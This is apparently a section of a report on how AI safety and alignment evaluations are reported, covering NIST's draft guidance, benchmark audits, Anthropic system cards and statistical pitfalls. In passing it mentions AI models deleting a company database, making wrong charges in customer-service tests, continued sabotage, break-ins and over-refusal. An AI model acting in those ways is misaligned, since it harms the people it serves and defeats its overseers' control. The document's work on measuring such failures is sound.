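The closest thing to an official standard is NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance for technical staff who evaluate models. NIST released it as a draft in January 2026 and described it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers uncertainty, suggests publishing results for individual test items as well as averages, and calls for evaluators to qualify their claims. This covers much of the third and fifth items on the list. But NIST wrote the draft mainly for capability tests, which don't require weighing helpfulness against harmlessness.

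The draft describes measuring a model's worst behaviour as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and recommend reporting the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. They point out that an ordinary accuracy score counts an answer in the wrong format and a deleted company database as equal failures. They also support publishing full transcripts. When they reviewed transcripts from a simulated customer-service test, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the final scores would not have shown.

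In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, based its guide for outside evaluators on the NIST draft. The guide advises evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure, measure the components separately, and check automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample. It doesn't cover tests of how a model tends to behave, tests of refusals, or the interpretation of results, and most claims about alignment gains involve at least one of these.

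STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard from 2025, gives developers a template for explaining tests of dangerous capabilities in the documents they publish with a model. It began with chemistry and biology tests, which assess whether a model could help someone make a weapon. That is different from measuring how often the model gives harmful answers.

Only the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI creates firmer obligations. The Network notes that the code's safety chapter requires developers to show that their evaluations are internally valid, apply outside the test and can be reproduced. Signing the code is voluntary, and it doesn't apply to a university group with a new alignment method. Such a group answers mostly to reviewers and conference organisers, who could adopt the seven items without waiting for a regulator.

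### How much do researchers report?

Actual reporting falls far short of this guidance. *Measuring what matters* (2025), a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, as *EvalSafetyGap* notes. The review concerned construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A confidence interval doesn't establish construct validity, but without one, readers can't tell whether a difference between two scores is more than noise.

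The situation may not have improved much since then. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, December 2026) still lists missing statistical tests among the common flaws in evaluations of AI agents, and argues that benchmarks should help diagnose failures instead of producing only an average.

The largest audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It checks each record for basic details such as the prompt and the settings, and at least one was missing for 96.5% of the results. Where a developer and an outside group had reported comparable results, the developers' records contained none of the required details, compared with 16.6% of them in the outside groups' records. The true figures could be somewhat better, because some details may appear in the original papers but not in the databases searched.

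Missing details make disagreements between reported scores hard to resolve. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with.

### What Anthropic's system cards do well

Developers of the leading models report far more than most research papers do. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports harmlessness and over-refusal separately, each with and without the standing instructions from its website. It also explains how strictly it graded the answers. These details cover the fourth item on the list and much of the first.

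Reporting these rates to two decimal places implies more precision than such tests can provide. Measuring Fable 5.1's harmful-response rate of 5.33% to within 0.05 points would take about 775,000 unrelated prompts, even with a perfect judge. The rate also combines seven languages. If it were 4% in six of them, it would be over 13% in the seventh. Anyone who plans to use the model in one language therefore needs the figure for that language.

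The June card for Mythos 5 includes narrower tests on which the model did worse than its predecessors, including one by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Publishing unfavourable results from an outside tester is good practice. The card's broad audit is less informative about severe failures, because Anthropic published average scores, which a few terrible sessions would barely change. A count of the sessions with the worst possible score would make those failures easier to notice.

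Anthropic's later account of the four break-ins comes closer to providing the sixth item. It gives the number of incidents and the number of transcripts searched, and describes what each model did. Developers could report the worst results of their planned tests the same way, before anything goes wrong outside the laboratory.

### Is fuller reporting too expensive?

Four of the seven items take almost no extra work to report. Researchers who publish a net win rate have already counted the wins and losses, and they had to calculate each model's result before averaging. Over-refusal, severe failures and the wider confidence interval take more work because they require new tests or repeated training.

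The cost of extra judges is manageable. Ji and colleagues needed 1,400 × 11 × 2 = 30,800 verdicts to compare Aligner-7B's rewrites with the originals on the risky questions. Using three judges with three sets of instructions each would raise this to 277,200. But researchers could run all nine combinations on a random tenth of the questions, which takes 27,720 verdicts, to estimate how much the choice of judge and wording matters. Messing recommends such a pilot, and found that one gave the same broad guidance as a full study eight times its size. For the same money, judging fewer answers with more judges reduced the projected standard error on a safety test by 9%.

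Training a large model a second time can cost as much as the first. A group that can't afford to do so should still publish, but should present the result as evidence about one trained model and leave claims about the method to others who can repeat the training.

Filling in forms also takes time. Reuel and colleagues say that earlier checklists took a lot of effort, duplicated work and never became widespread. Their system therefore fills in records automatically from existing databases, and no field is compulsory. But in a draft standard for AI documentation, NIST reports that many organisations, especially companies, expect standard formats to reduce the time and expertise needed to write and read documentation.

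### Short abstracts and long tables

A report can be thorough without making everyone read all of it. The rewritten Aligner result takes about 90 words, which is a lot for an abstract, but it could replace less useful sentences there. The full tables can go in an appendix or a data file. Reuel and colleagues provide two views of each record, one for researchers and one for policymakers, and let readers trace every score to the test and scoring rule behind it. With such a link, anyone who clicked on Aligner's 68.9% would have found the emotional messages and summaries.

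If a paper contains only separate scores, some readers will still rank the models by averaging those scores with equal weights, which may be worse than any weights the researchers would have chosen. Researchers therefore have good reason to publish a composite score alongside the separate ones, explaining how they chose the weights and which weights would change the order of the models. Where the confidence interval for the difference between two models includes zero, the ranking should show them as tied.

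The most serious objection is that a long table can hide a bad result as effectively as an average can. A paper with 200 figures may satisfy every item on the list and still leave the one alarming figure on page 40, and the researchers can truthfully say they disclosed it. In the June card for Mythos 5, for example, readers had to find the rise in continued sabotage among many better results.

Researchers can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which results will go in the abstract. For example, they could always report the worst result and the largest decline next to the average. Sorting each table by the size of the loss would also help. Reviewers can easily check both practices, unlike a general request for balance.

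The rule has a statistical drawback, because the worst of many results is usually partly due to bad luck. Suppose all 33 helpfulness scores for Aligner on HarmfulQA had the same true value and independent standard errors of 3.6 points. The lowest would still be about 7.5 points below that value on average. Researchers should retest the worst case on new prompts before drawing conclusions from it, and publish both results. They should describe a severe failure even if the retest doesn't reproduce it, because a retest of ordinary size would probably miss a rare failure.
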